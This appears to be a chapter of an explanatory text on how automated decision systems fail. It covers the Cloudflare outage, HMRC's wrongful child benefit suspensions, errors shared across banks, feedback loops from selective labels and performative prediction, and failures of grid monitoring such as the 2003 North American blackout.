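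An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customers saw errors. At about 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by routing the storage and login services around the failing proxy. They were not confident that the feature file was to blame until 13:37, about two hours after the test detected the problem. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an older file that worked. Most traffic then recovered, but a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard for most of the following hour. The last services came back at 17:06.

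### Failing open, closed or stale

When a check breaks, the system around it still has to handle each case. The system fails open if it lets everything through, fails closed if it lets nothing through, and fails stale if it keeps using the last version of its data or model that worked.

The cost rule for thresholds can help decide whether a system should fail open or fail closed. The imaginary detector screened 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent, and we again assume that a false alarm costs €5 and a missed fraud €95.

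| | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector works | 140 | 440 | €15,500 |
| Detector fails open | 200 | 0 | €19,000 |
| Detector fails closed | 0 | 99,800 | €499,000 |

Failing open is much cheaper here. Without a score, the bank's best estimate of any payment's fraud risk is the base rate of 0.2%, far below the 5% threshold that these costs imply. But if fraudsters learn that the detector is down and push the share of fraudulent payments above 5%, refusing all payments becomes cheaper.

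A login service should fail closed, because a single wrong admission can be very harmful. Cloudflare's login service did so during the outage, so many people could not reach their applications, but nobody got in without a check. Industrial plants have a harder choice, because stopping a machine can itself be dangerous.

When an update is faulty, going back to the last working version ("failing stale") is often better than allowing everything through ("failing open") or blocking everything ("failing closed"), since a bot detector or fraud model that is an hour old has usually lost little accuracy. This requires a working stored copy and a way to recognise that the new version is bad. It also becomes riskier with time, as attackers find tricks that the old version doesn't cover.

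The zero scores from Cloudflare's older proxy were a poor fallback because they looked like real results. The zeros had much the same effect as failing closed for customers who blocked bots, and no effect for everyone else. A separate value meaning "no score" would have let customers decide what to do with unscored requests.

On 5 December 2025 another configuration change took down 28% of the applications on Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the repairs that followed, which the company finished in April 2026. Before the outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages, beginning with its own employees' traffic, and automatically reversed any release that caused trouble. But it sent configuration changes, including new feature files, everywhere at once. Most configuration changes now go through a similar staged process. If the bot detector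 receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the old one, and if it has no old file, it fails open, meaning it lets traffic through.

Cloudflare also had to make its network easier to repair. During both outages, its security systems had kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. The company built backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April. New coding rules require each service to check that its inputs are in the expected state, and AI reviewers flag code that may break the rules.

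The company writes that this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for the crash of the newer proxy, because a trial on a small share of traffic would have produced errors at once. It is less clear for the zero scores, because the older proxy produced no errors and a monitor that counted only errors would not have detected the problem. A check on the file's format also wouldn't catch a future file with the right number of features but the wrong values.

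### HMRC's child benefit checks

In the same autumn, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrongly suspended child benefit for thousands of families. *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes the harm to a malfunctioning AI system, but the evidence points to data matching rather than a learned model. HMRC told government auditors that staff, not software, decided whether to suspend payments. Still, thousands of those decisions relied on the same incomplete records, so the error spread much as it would from a faulty feature in a model.

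The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find families who were still receiving child benefit after leaving the UK. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and in general they must live in the UK. HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying for years after the family has emigrated. The Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

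The airline records had known gaps. Airlines send in passenger details before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The comparison covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. The same could happen to a family that flew from Northern Ireland and came back over the land border from the Republic of Ireland. Some records were wrong. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* reports that Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, lost her payments because she had supposedly moved to Spain. She had never been there and had no passport.

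In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff made up for many of these gaps by checking payroll records before contacting anyone. If a claimant still had a job in the UK, HMRC normally dropped the case. The check could not help self-employed people, who don't appear in those records. In the remaining cases, HMRC suspended payments immediately and asked for evidence that the family lived in the UK.

HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, but without the payroll check at the start. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who took their place. Staff at an internal workshop therefore moved the check to the end of the process. As a result, parents with British jobs could lose their payments and then have to prove where they lived.

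Another change happened by accident. The Home Office data now covered absences over the previous five years, up from 12 months in the pilot. HMRC noticed this only after the expansion had begun, because about the same share of claimants matched as before. Likewise, if a bank always flags the same share of payments, that share won't reveal a change in its data. The longer period made some mistakes more likely, such as questioning a family about an absence that ended before the child was born.

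HMRC also increased the burden of proof by sending travellers to most European countries an untested form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. Internal auditors later found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these decisions. According to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, an assessment made before the suspensions had described the risk of such errors as "remote" and "tolerable".

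HMRC began slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, but then opened more than 21,000 in the six weeks from 15 September. Claimants had a month to reply, so HMRC suspended most of the payments before it could learn much from the replies to earlier letters. By mid-October, calls from claimants and complaints from members of Parliament had made the problem clear, and HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. It brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 families' payments by mid-November. HMRC also let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone.

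### Why the published percentages differ

The audit office found that 38% of the cases in the expanded scheme were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC's own figure for the pilot is 61%. The table shows the counts behind these percentages as of April 2026.

| | Pilot | Expanded scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 | 5,327 |
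| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

For the pilot, HMRC divided the number of ineligible claimants (2,245) by the number of people it had sent an enquiry (3,656). The National Audit Office divided the same 2,245 by all 4,183 matches, including the 527 people whom the payroll check had cleared before any enquiry. The second method makes the pilot comparable with the expanded scheme, in which everyone received an enquiry and the payroll check came later.

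If HMRC had cleared the 5,327 people with British jobs before contacting anyone, the share of enquiries involving ineligible claimants would have risen from 38% to roughly 49%, closing about half of the gap with the pilot's 61%. HMRC attributes the lower rate to accepting confirmation by telephone, which probably let some ineligible people keep their benefit. The longer look-back may also have contributed, but the audit office does not estimate its effect.

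HMRC ended payments to people who never answered its letters, even without proof that they had emigrated, so the "ineligible" total presumably includes some families who were entitled to the money. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter that the number of ineligible claimants had fallen from about 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July, partly because claimants had asked for a review and supplied more evidence. About 14,400 families had turned out to be eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people who received an enquiry (90%) were eligible.

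Press reports gave very different totals. The Detail reported that 63% of the families were legitimate claimants, because HMRC had confirmed 14,994 of the 23,794 as eligible by 30 November 2025. It compared this with 46% in the pilot, but the 46% includes people the payroll check had cleared before they lost any money. Of the pilot claimants whose payments HMRC suspended, 39% were eligible. The Detail also reported that only 4.3% of claimants had turned out to be fraudulent, but 7,781 cases were still open at the time. HMRC closed most ineligible cases later, so their share of closed cases rose from 8% in November to 41% in February.

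Even the November count is uncertain. The figure of 14,994 came from a minister's written answer to Parliament, but the table in Marks's letter shows only about 10,800 eligible families for that month. Neither source explains the difference. Later, The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* put wrong suspensions at around 13,700. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) described all of the roughly 23,000 families as wrongly stripped of their benefit, but that total includes ineligible claimants.

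### Savings and redesign

HMRC estimates that the expanded scheme saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it originally assumed for the financial year. The estimate works out at about £6,300 per ineligible claimant, or around four and a half years of child benefit for one child, so it depends heavily on how long HMRC would otherwise have kept paying. HMRC has not yet published the cost of the corrections. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

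HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. Families now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything, and the first form has at most 18 questions. The travel data include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic, and cases where the child was born after the absence. After the restart, HMRC initially opened only 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case.

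By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. That share could still change a lot, as it did in the first round. The audit office thinks HMRC should continue to use the data, and the results support this, since even the badly run version found thousands of people who were probably not entitled to the benefit. Most of the avoidable harm came from HMRC suspending payments before looking for evidence it already held or could have asked for.

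Marks expects the scheme to save less than the government's forecast of roughly £350 million over five years. One proposal for making up the difference is to look further back in the travel records, this time on purpose and with safeguards for absences that came before the claim. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays many other British benefits, is also considering how it could use the Home Office data. If it relies on the same records, one cancelled trip could put several of a family's payments at risk at once.

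### When many institutions make the same mistake

If one bank wrongly refuses an applicant, that person can try another, but this helps only if the banks make different mistakes. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 2% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, so this would almost certainly happen to nobody among a million good applicants. If all five use the same model with the same data and threshold, the chance is 2%, and every bank would refuse the same 20,000 people.

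No bank could detect this from its own figures, because each one refuses 2% of good applicants whether or not the banks share a model. If good applicants applied to all five banks, about 9.6% would be refused at least once with independent errors, compared with 2% under the shared model. The shared model therefore harms fewer people, but the harm to each is much worse because all five banks refuse them.

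This can happen even if the banks share only a data source rather than a whole model. If only a tenth of each bank's wrong refusals came from errors in a credit file that all five buy, all five would refuse the same 0.2% or so of good applicants. That is still more than 600,000 times the rate if their errors were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2022 that wide use of the same datasets and foundation models would lead the same people to lose out repeatedly, which they called "outcome homogenization" (Stanford HAI, *When AI Systems Systemically Fail*, 2023). Toups, Bommasani and colleagues then measured how often commercial systems fail together in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They used 11 datasets and, for each task, three systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If the systems failed independently,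 the share of cases that all three get wrong would equal the product of their error rates. The table compares that product with the actual share for three of the datasets.

| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FER+, emotions in faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
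| WAIMAI, sentiment of texts | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On all 11 datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. These joint failures often made up about half of the most accurate system's errors. Improving the models didn't help much. When Amazon's system improved on the WAIMAI dataset between 2020 and 2021, it got 303 more cases right, but none were cases that both of its competitors had got wrong. Across all the improvements in the study, an average of 10% of the newly correct cases were ones that all three systems had previously got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains.

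Even unrelated systems don't fail entirely independently, because some cases, such as a recording that is mostly noise, are hard for all of them. Toups and colleagues reply that difficulty depends on who is judging, and that they easily labelled a random sample of the faces that every system had misread. But the companies don't disclose their training data, so the study can't establish whether shared data or methods caused the joint failures. It also includes no credit or fraud models.

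People also make shared errors. The researchers also compared three models with two dermatologists on images of skin lesions, and the doctors' results were even more alike than the models'. Only the models had the problem that their results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin. A bank that replaced a shared model with human judgment might therefore still refuse many of the same people as its competitors.

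Financial authorities have warned about correlated errors but have done little to measure them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* pointed out in April 2025 that weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. Errors could also spread through updates. Members noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that firms have limited control over these changes. A bad update could then affect many banks at once, as a bad file did on Cloudflare's network.

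The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how financial firms use AI, but only a few collected data on whether AI makes firms' market behaviour more alike. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has since issued 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI.

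Britain has a regime for supervising suppliers that are critical to the financial system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the chair of the Treasury Committee complained that the government still wasn't using the regime, and that a minister expected the first companies to be chosen for it that year. Knowing which suppliers banks share would help, but it wouldn't show how often their models fail the same people. A regulator could measure that by running several banks' models on the same past applications with known outcomes and counting the good applicants whom all of them refuse.

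## What happens when a system learns from its own decisions?

A regulator that tested banks' models on past applications would find no repayment records for the applicants who were refused. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label, meaning a recorded right answer such as "repaid" or "fraud".

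Payments companies lack labels for the payments they block. Benefit agencies instead lack labels for the claims they leave alone, because only an investigation produces a label. A model like Smart Check can therefore learn only from people whom somebody already suspected.

A talk about the fraud models of Stripe, an online payment processor, gives the example of a company that blocks every payment its model scores above 50 (transcribed by InfoQ). A business complains that this is turning away good customers, and somebody suggests raising the limit to 70. Nobody can tell what would happen, because the company blocked the payments that scored between 50 and 70 and has no outcomes for them. For the same reason, it can't calculate the model's precision or recall.

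Tests on accepted cases can mislead too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models on approved applicants misstated both accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Comparing refused applicants with similar approved ones doesn't fully solve this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a human decision-maker, such as a judge, may have known something that isn't in the data, so two people with identical records may carry different risks.

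### Late labels and drift

Other labels arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a working fraud detection system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week or ten days. A model trained on the previous day's payments would therefore learn from records in which about 70% of the newly compromised cards still looked normal. Some labels never arrive, because investigators can check only a few alerts. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that other frauds come to light only if customers report them, which is unlikely if they rarely read their statements.

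Late labels are a bigger problem when the data are drifting. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift. In virtual drift, the mix of cases changes but the risk of each kind stays the same, as when a bank gains thousands of students who shop late at night. In real drift, the risk itself changes, as when fraudsters start making small supermarket payments, a kind of transaction that used to be safe.

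According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), fraudsters tend to change their tactics gradually, but a change to the shopping platform can alter the data overnight. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old tactics to see whether the system still catches them. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, so a company knows how long it must wait before treating a payment as legitimate, but waiting that long leaves its training data out of date.

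### Two districts and 1,000 investigations

Outside changes can cause drift, but a system's own decisions can also distort the data it learns from. Suppose a city has two districts of equal size, and 2% of the benefit claims in each are fraudulent. Out of habit, the city runs 800 of its 1,000 yearly investigations in district A and 200 in district B. On average, investigators will find 16 frauds in A and 4 in B. The table shows how three rules would divide next year's investigations.

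| Rule | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to frauds found (16 to 4) | 800 | 200 |
| All to the district with more frauds found | 1,000 | 0 |
| In proportion to frauds found per investigation (2% to 2%) | 500 | 500 |

Under the first rule, the 800–200 split repeats every year. The split even looks accurate, because the city expects to find 80% of the frauds in A and does. The second rule is worse, because the city will never again find a fraud in B.

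Dividing by the number of investigations fixes the problem, as long as investigators choose cases the same way in both districts. If they picked claims at random in A but followed up tips in B, the two rates would not be comparable. The city could also set aside some investigations for claims drawn at random from the whole city. Both methods give rough estimates when there are few investigations. With 200 investigations and a true rate of 2%, there is about a 9% chance of finding one fraud or none, which would make B look much more honest than it is.

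Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the long-run effects of such rules. In their model, a police officer chooses between two areas each day by drawing a ball from an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each area. The officer puts the ball back, goes to the matching area, and adds another ball of the same colour if they find a crime there. The aim is to visit each area in proportion to its share of crime.

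If both areas have the same crime rate, A's share of the balls settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend only on how many balls each area had at the start. If A starts with 16 balls and B with 4, A's final share would average 80% and would be above half in more than 99% of runs. If the crime rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate gets all the visits in the long run. With rates of 10% and 11%, for example, it should get about 52% of them.

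The researchers also ran simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. When visits were split between the two areas with the most recorded crime, the top area should have received 56.7% of them, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. PredPol, a commercial program for directing patrols, also gave unreliable results in the simulations.

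Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B, which cancels out the difference in visits. Giving each crime a weight that shrinks as visits increase has the same effect. With this change, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct split. All of this assumes that officers and residents record crime equally well everywhere, which the researchers doubt.

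### Rotterdam's training data

Rotterdam's welfare system met many of the conditions for such a loop. From 2017 to 2021, the city used models to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, on purpose or by mistake. Each year, it investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores and retrained the model on the results of past investigations. Lighthouse Reports obtained one of these models.

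The city's training data mixed some randomly chosen recipients with people it had investigated because of anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important feature, and being young raised a person's score.

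Lighthouse Reports did not receive the outcomes of individual investigations, so it could not test whether the model got worse from year to year. A model that learns rates instead of counts has a partial safeguard, because if it wrongly flags many young people, their clean results will appear in the next year's data. This safeguard does not work for groups that the model wrongly scores as safe, because investigators rarely check them.

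### Predictions that change the outcome

A system's decisions can change outcomes as well as affect which outcomes people see. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

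Let θ be a model's settings, D(θ) the data that result from using the model, and ℓ the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Retraining instead selects the model with the lowest loss on data influenced by the previous model. If that is the model already in use, it is performatively stable, and further retraining changes nothing.

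Invented numbers make one of their examples easier to follow. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers default when the bank predicts 50%, and each additional percentage point in the prediction raises the default rate by 0.2 points. The bank predicts 70%, and 74% default. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, both numbers settle at 75%. The model is now stable and looks perfectly accurate, although its predictions caused five of those 75 percentage points.

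Under squared-error loss, the model that minimises performative risk predicts a default rate of 83.3%, which raises the actual rate to 76.7%. Its predictions are too high, but its loss is lower because more one-sided outcomes are easier to predict. A bank that used this model would therefore harm these borrowers more than one that kept retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to more cases by also counting a random mixture of models as stable.

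Results like these usually assume that the bank learns every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly retraining can go when the bank learns outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Every applicant in the example would repay. Type A makes up 90% of applicants and type B the rest, and the model is so crude that raising its estimate for one type lowers it for the other. With full data, the model would rate both types equally and the bank would accept everyone. But if the bank begins by accepting only type B, its data contain only type B borrowers who repaid. Retraining then pushes the model as far as its settings allow towards predicting that type A will default.

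The researchers also compared several remedies in a simulation with 400 rounds of lending. Reusing data from earlier rounds gave almost the same results as training only on the latest accepted applicants. The best method assumed the worst about refused applicants, within limits set by the results of similar accepted ones. However, it requires an estimate of how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar people, which data from accepted applicants alone can't provide. The researchers obtained one by accepting a few applicants at random.

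### The same loop in recommendations

Recommenders have selective labels too, because users can't click on posts they aren't shown. Showing a post produces clicks, and the clicks lead the system to show it and similar posts more often. This loop could narrow what each person chooses or concentrate everyone's attention on the same popular items. Either effect could matter even if, as Lucas, Mariman and colleagues (2025) found, slanted recommendations have only limited effects on opinions.

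Simulations have given mixed results. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchase data and concluded that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few items. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) revised the first conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. They tested eight recommendation algorithms on Amazon data and on listening data from Last.fm, retraining each one monthly for two simulated years. People who followed recommendations more often generally made more varied choices, but everyone's choices became less varied over time.

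It's doubtful that recommendations caused this decline, which was similar at every rate of following them tested, including zero. The simulated people drew 40% of the items they considered from their own past choices, so their habits would probably have narrowed anyway. The evidence that recommendations affect total demand is stronger, at least for some algorithms. With one, the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases (0 if all items sell equally, close to 1 if a few take nearly all sales) was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm, demand became only slightly more or less concentrated.

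In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed a Netflix experiment with 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the existing recommender while the other received every update to it. The updates shifted viewing from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, but the least popular half gained almost nothing. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays.

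This is good evidence that improving a recommender doesn't have to concentrate demand. But the researchers all worked for Netflix, and they compared a mature recommender with a slightly better one, so the experiment can't show what people would watch without recommendations. It also provides little evidence about the variety of each person's viewing. Both Aridor's and Barlacchi's teams cite a 2020 experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations spread total listening more widely but made individuals' listening less varied, the reverse of the 2025 simulation's result.

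The loop can also hide what people want. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to get people to go to bed. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted the ranking of videos of celebrities telling viewers to sleep, for a random tenth of its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and that use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

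Each user received at most one boosted reminder, so the reminders themselves can't explain such a lasting effect. Luo and colleagues think the system had rarely shown celebrity videos to many people who would have liked them, so it had never collected the clicks that would have revealed their interest. The reminders produced those clicks, and the system responded by recommending more celebrity content. The changes in people's feeds fit this explanation, though it remains an inference from users' behaviour.

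### Detecting drift and feedback

The easiest way to look for drift is a statistical test that compares recent inputs or scores with older ones. It needs no labels, so it can flag a change before chargebacks arrive. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) says that researchers mostly diagnose drift only after errors have increased, and proposes a way to detect shifts earlier, using data on Belgian card payments.

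Such tests can miss fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers well, because the inputs can look the same as before while the risk behind them changes. With millions of payments, a test will also flag differences too small to matter, and somebody has to look into each alarm. A basic test also can't show whether the model's own predictions caused the drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) covers methods for detecting drift caused this way.

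Companies can measure a system's effects more directly with a holdout group, a random set of people whom they exclude from a change. The drawback is that these people get a slightly worse service. In Netflix's experiment, for example, subscribers with the updated recommender watched 0.37% more than the control group.

Holdout groups work less well when the change being tested also affects the holdout group. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of reserving some places in a major short-video platform's feeds for new and little-watched videos. A video that became popular through these places would also have spread to the control group, so they divided both the users and the videos between the groups. With reserved places, about 50% more videos received at least 10,000 positive reactions within three months, and the gains were similar at thresholds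 of one million and ten million. Showing people unfamiliar videos tends to reduce engagement at first, but *Online Matching* (2023) measured a loss of only 0.05% in one large experiment.

For blocked payments, the equivalent is to approve some of them at random. Manapat's talk about Stripe, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, explains that this randomness lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased training data for the next one. Suppose a bank's system flags 10,000 payments a month, and the bank approves 500 of them at random. If 60 turn out to be fraudulent, the estimated precision is 12%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. At the costs used earlier, the 60 frauds cost €5,700, but the bank saves €2,200 by not refusing 440 good payments, so the information costs a net €3,500.

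*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 small loans that the German lender Kreditech granted at random, without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans it had approved in the normal way. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) used data from a randomised trial to measure what lenders can gain by correcting for the missing repayment data on refused applicants. Guessing whether these applicants would have repaid and training on the guesses helped only modestly. Correcting the evaluation of the model helped more, and using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

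Random welfare investigations place a burden on claimants. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, about 98 of every 100 people chosen will have to answer questions although they have committed no fraud. A city can reduce this burden by checking documents instead of visiting homes, and random selection at least spreads it evenly.

### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining is the usual response to drift. It works well if the change came from outside the system and the new labels cover every kind of case, but it can make matters worse if the labels depend on the old model's decisions.

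A bank's model might block every payment to a certain shop when most of them are legitimate and the rest are fraudulent. The bank then has to decide how to record the blocked payments. If it records them all as fraud, the next model will learn from labels that are mostly wrong and keep blocking good customers. If it leaves them out, the next model will have no recent examples of fraud at that shop and may start letting it through, which fraudsters who retry old tricks would soon notice.

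Retraining more often doesn't help, and it can add another error. A bank that retrains every day without waiting for late fraud labels will train each new model on data that marks many recent frauds as legitimate payments.

The bank can address this problem with the randomly approved payments, because whether they have labels does not depend on the old model's decisions. It can add them to the training data, weighting each one by the number of blocked payments it represents. It should also set some aside until their chargeback deadline has passed, then use them to compare the old and new models before switching.

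## What goes wrong when models watch or steer infrastructure?

A large bank can compare two fraud models on real outcomes because it sees fraud every day. But a power or water company may go years without the kind of failure it most wants to detect, so its engineers have to judge a model largely from simulators, test rigs and published benchmarks. All three can make the model look better than it is.

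### What the models do today

Electricity companies mostly use learned models for advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, also covers tools that could recommend actions to control-room staff. Southern California Edison's AWARE system looks for small distortions in the electrical waveform, which may reveal failing equipment before a fault occurs (T&D World, 2025). Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption is growing quickly in forecasting and planning but remains limited in autonomous real-time control.

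Researchers have gone much further in simulators. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to adjust how easily current flows through each remaining line after one fails. On a simplified 54-node model of the British grid, it reduced frequency fluctuations by about 53% on average across 105 possible line failures. The tests covered only one failed line at a time, and nobody has run the controller on a real grid.

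Cooling is a well-known exception. Google announced in 2018 that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, while a conventional local controller checked every instruction.

### Why few incidents are public

Documented cases of a learned model causing a blackout, contaminating a water supply or damaging a plant are hard to find. This fits with companies' cautious use of these models, but it is weak evidence that the models are safe. If 100 plants each ran a learned controller for a year, and each had a 3% risk of an accident that year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no accidents at all.

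Some incidents may also go unrecognised. If a model fails to warn of a worn bearing, the company will probably record the breakdown as a mechanical failure. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A utility in that position couldn't tell whether its model had contributed to an accident. Failures of older monitoring software are much better documented, and the best known contributed to the largest blackout in North American history.

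### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The alarm program that failed that afternoon was conventional software, not a learned model. It ran in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and stalled at about 14:14. The operators' screens still showed grid readings, but no new alarms appeared, and the operators got no notice that the program had stopped.

According to the final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the server running the alarm program failed at 14:41. The stalled alarm program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server and saw that all the expected programs were running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

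Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, though none was carrying more than its rated limit. Other grid operators phoned FirstEnergy with warnings, but its staff discounted them because their own system had raised no alarm. The organisation overseeing the regional grid had a separate tool for estimating the grid's condition, but its staff had switched off the tool's automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to switch them back on.

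Just before 16:06 another large line disconnected, and the failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The alarm program was only one of the causes. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for not trimming the trees and not understanding the weaknesses of its system.

An operator who sees no alarms can't tell whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has stopped working. Engineers can partly solve this with a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends every few seconds to show that it is working. A heartbeat is less useful for a learned detector, which can keep producing normal scores from a sensor whose readings have stopped changing. A better check is to periodically feed a copy of the detector a recording of a known fault and see whether it raises an alarm.

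### Too many alarms and too little practice

Operators can also miss a problem because they receive too many alarms. Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. Power grids have the same problem on a smaller scale. Kroposki (2025) notes in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms.

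Learned models could reduce the flood of alarms or add to it. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an AI tool, developed with US government funding, that helps operators interpret alarms. But a new detector also produces false alarms. If it scores one reading every ten seconds, it produces 8,640 scores a day, and a false positive rate of 1% means about 86 false flags. Many of these would come in runs that an operator sees as a single alarm, but false alarms could still outnumber real faults, which could be years apart. The CISA guidance warns that such errors can lead to needless shutdowns and tells companies to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events.

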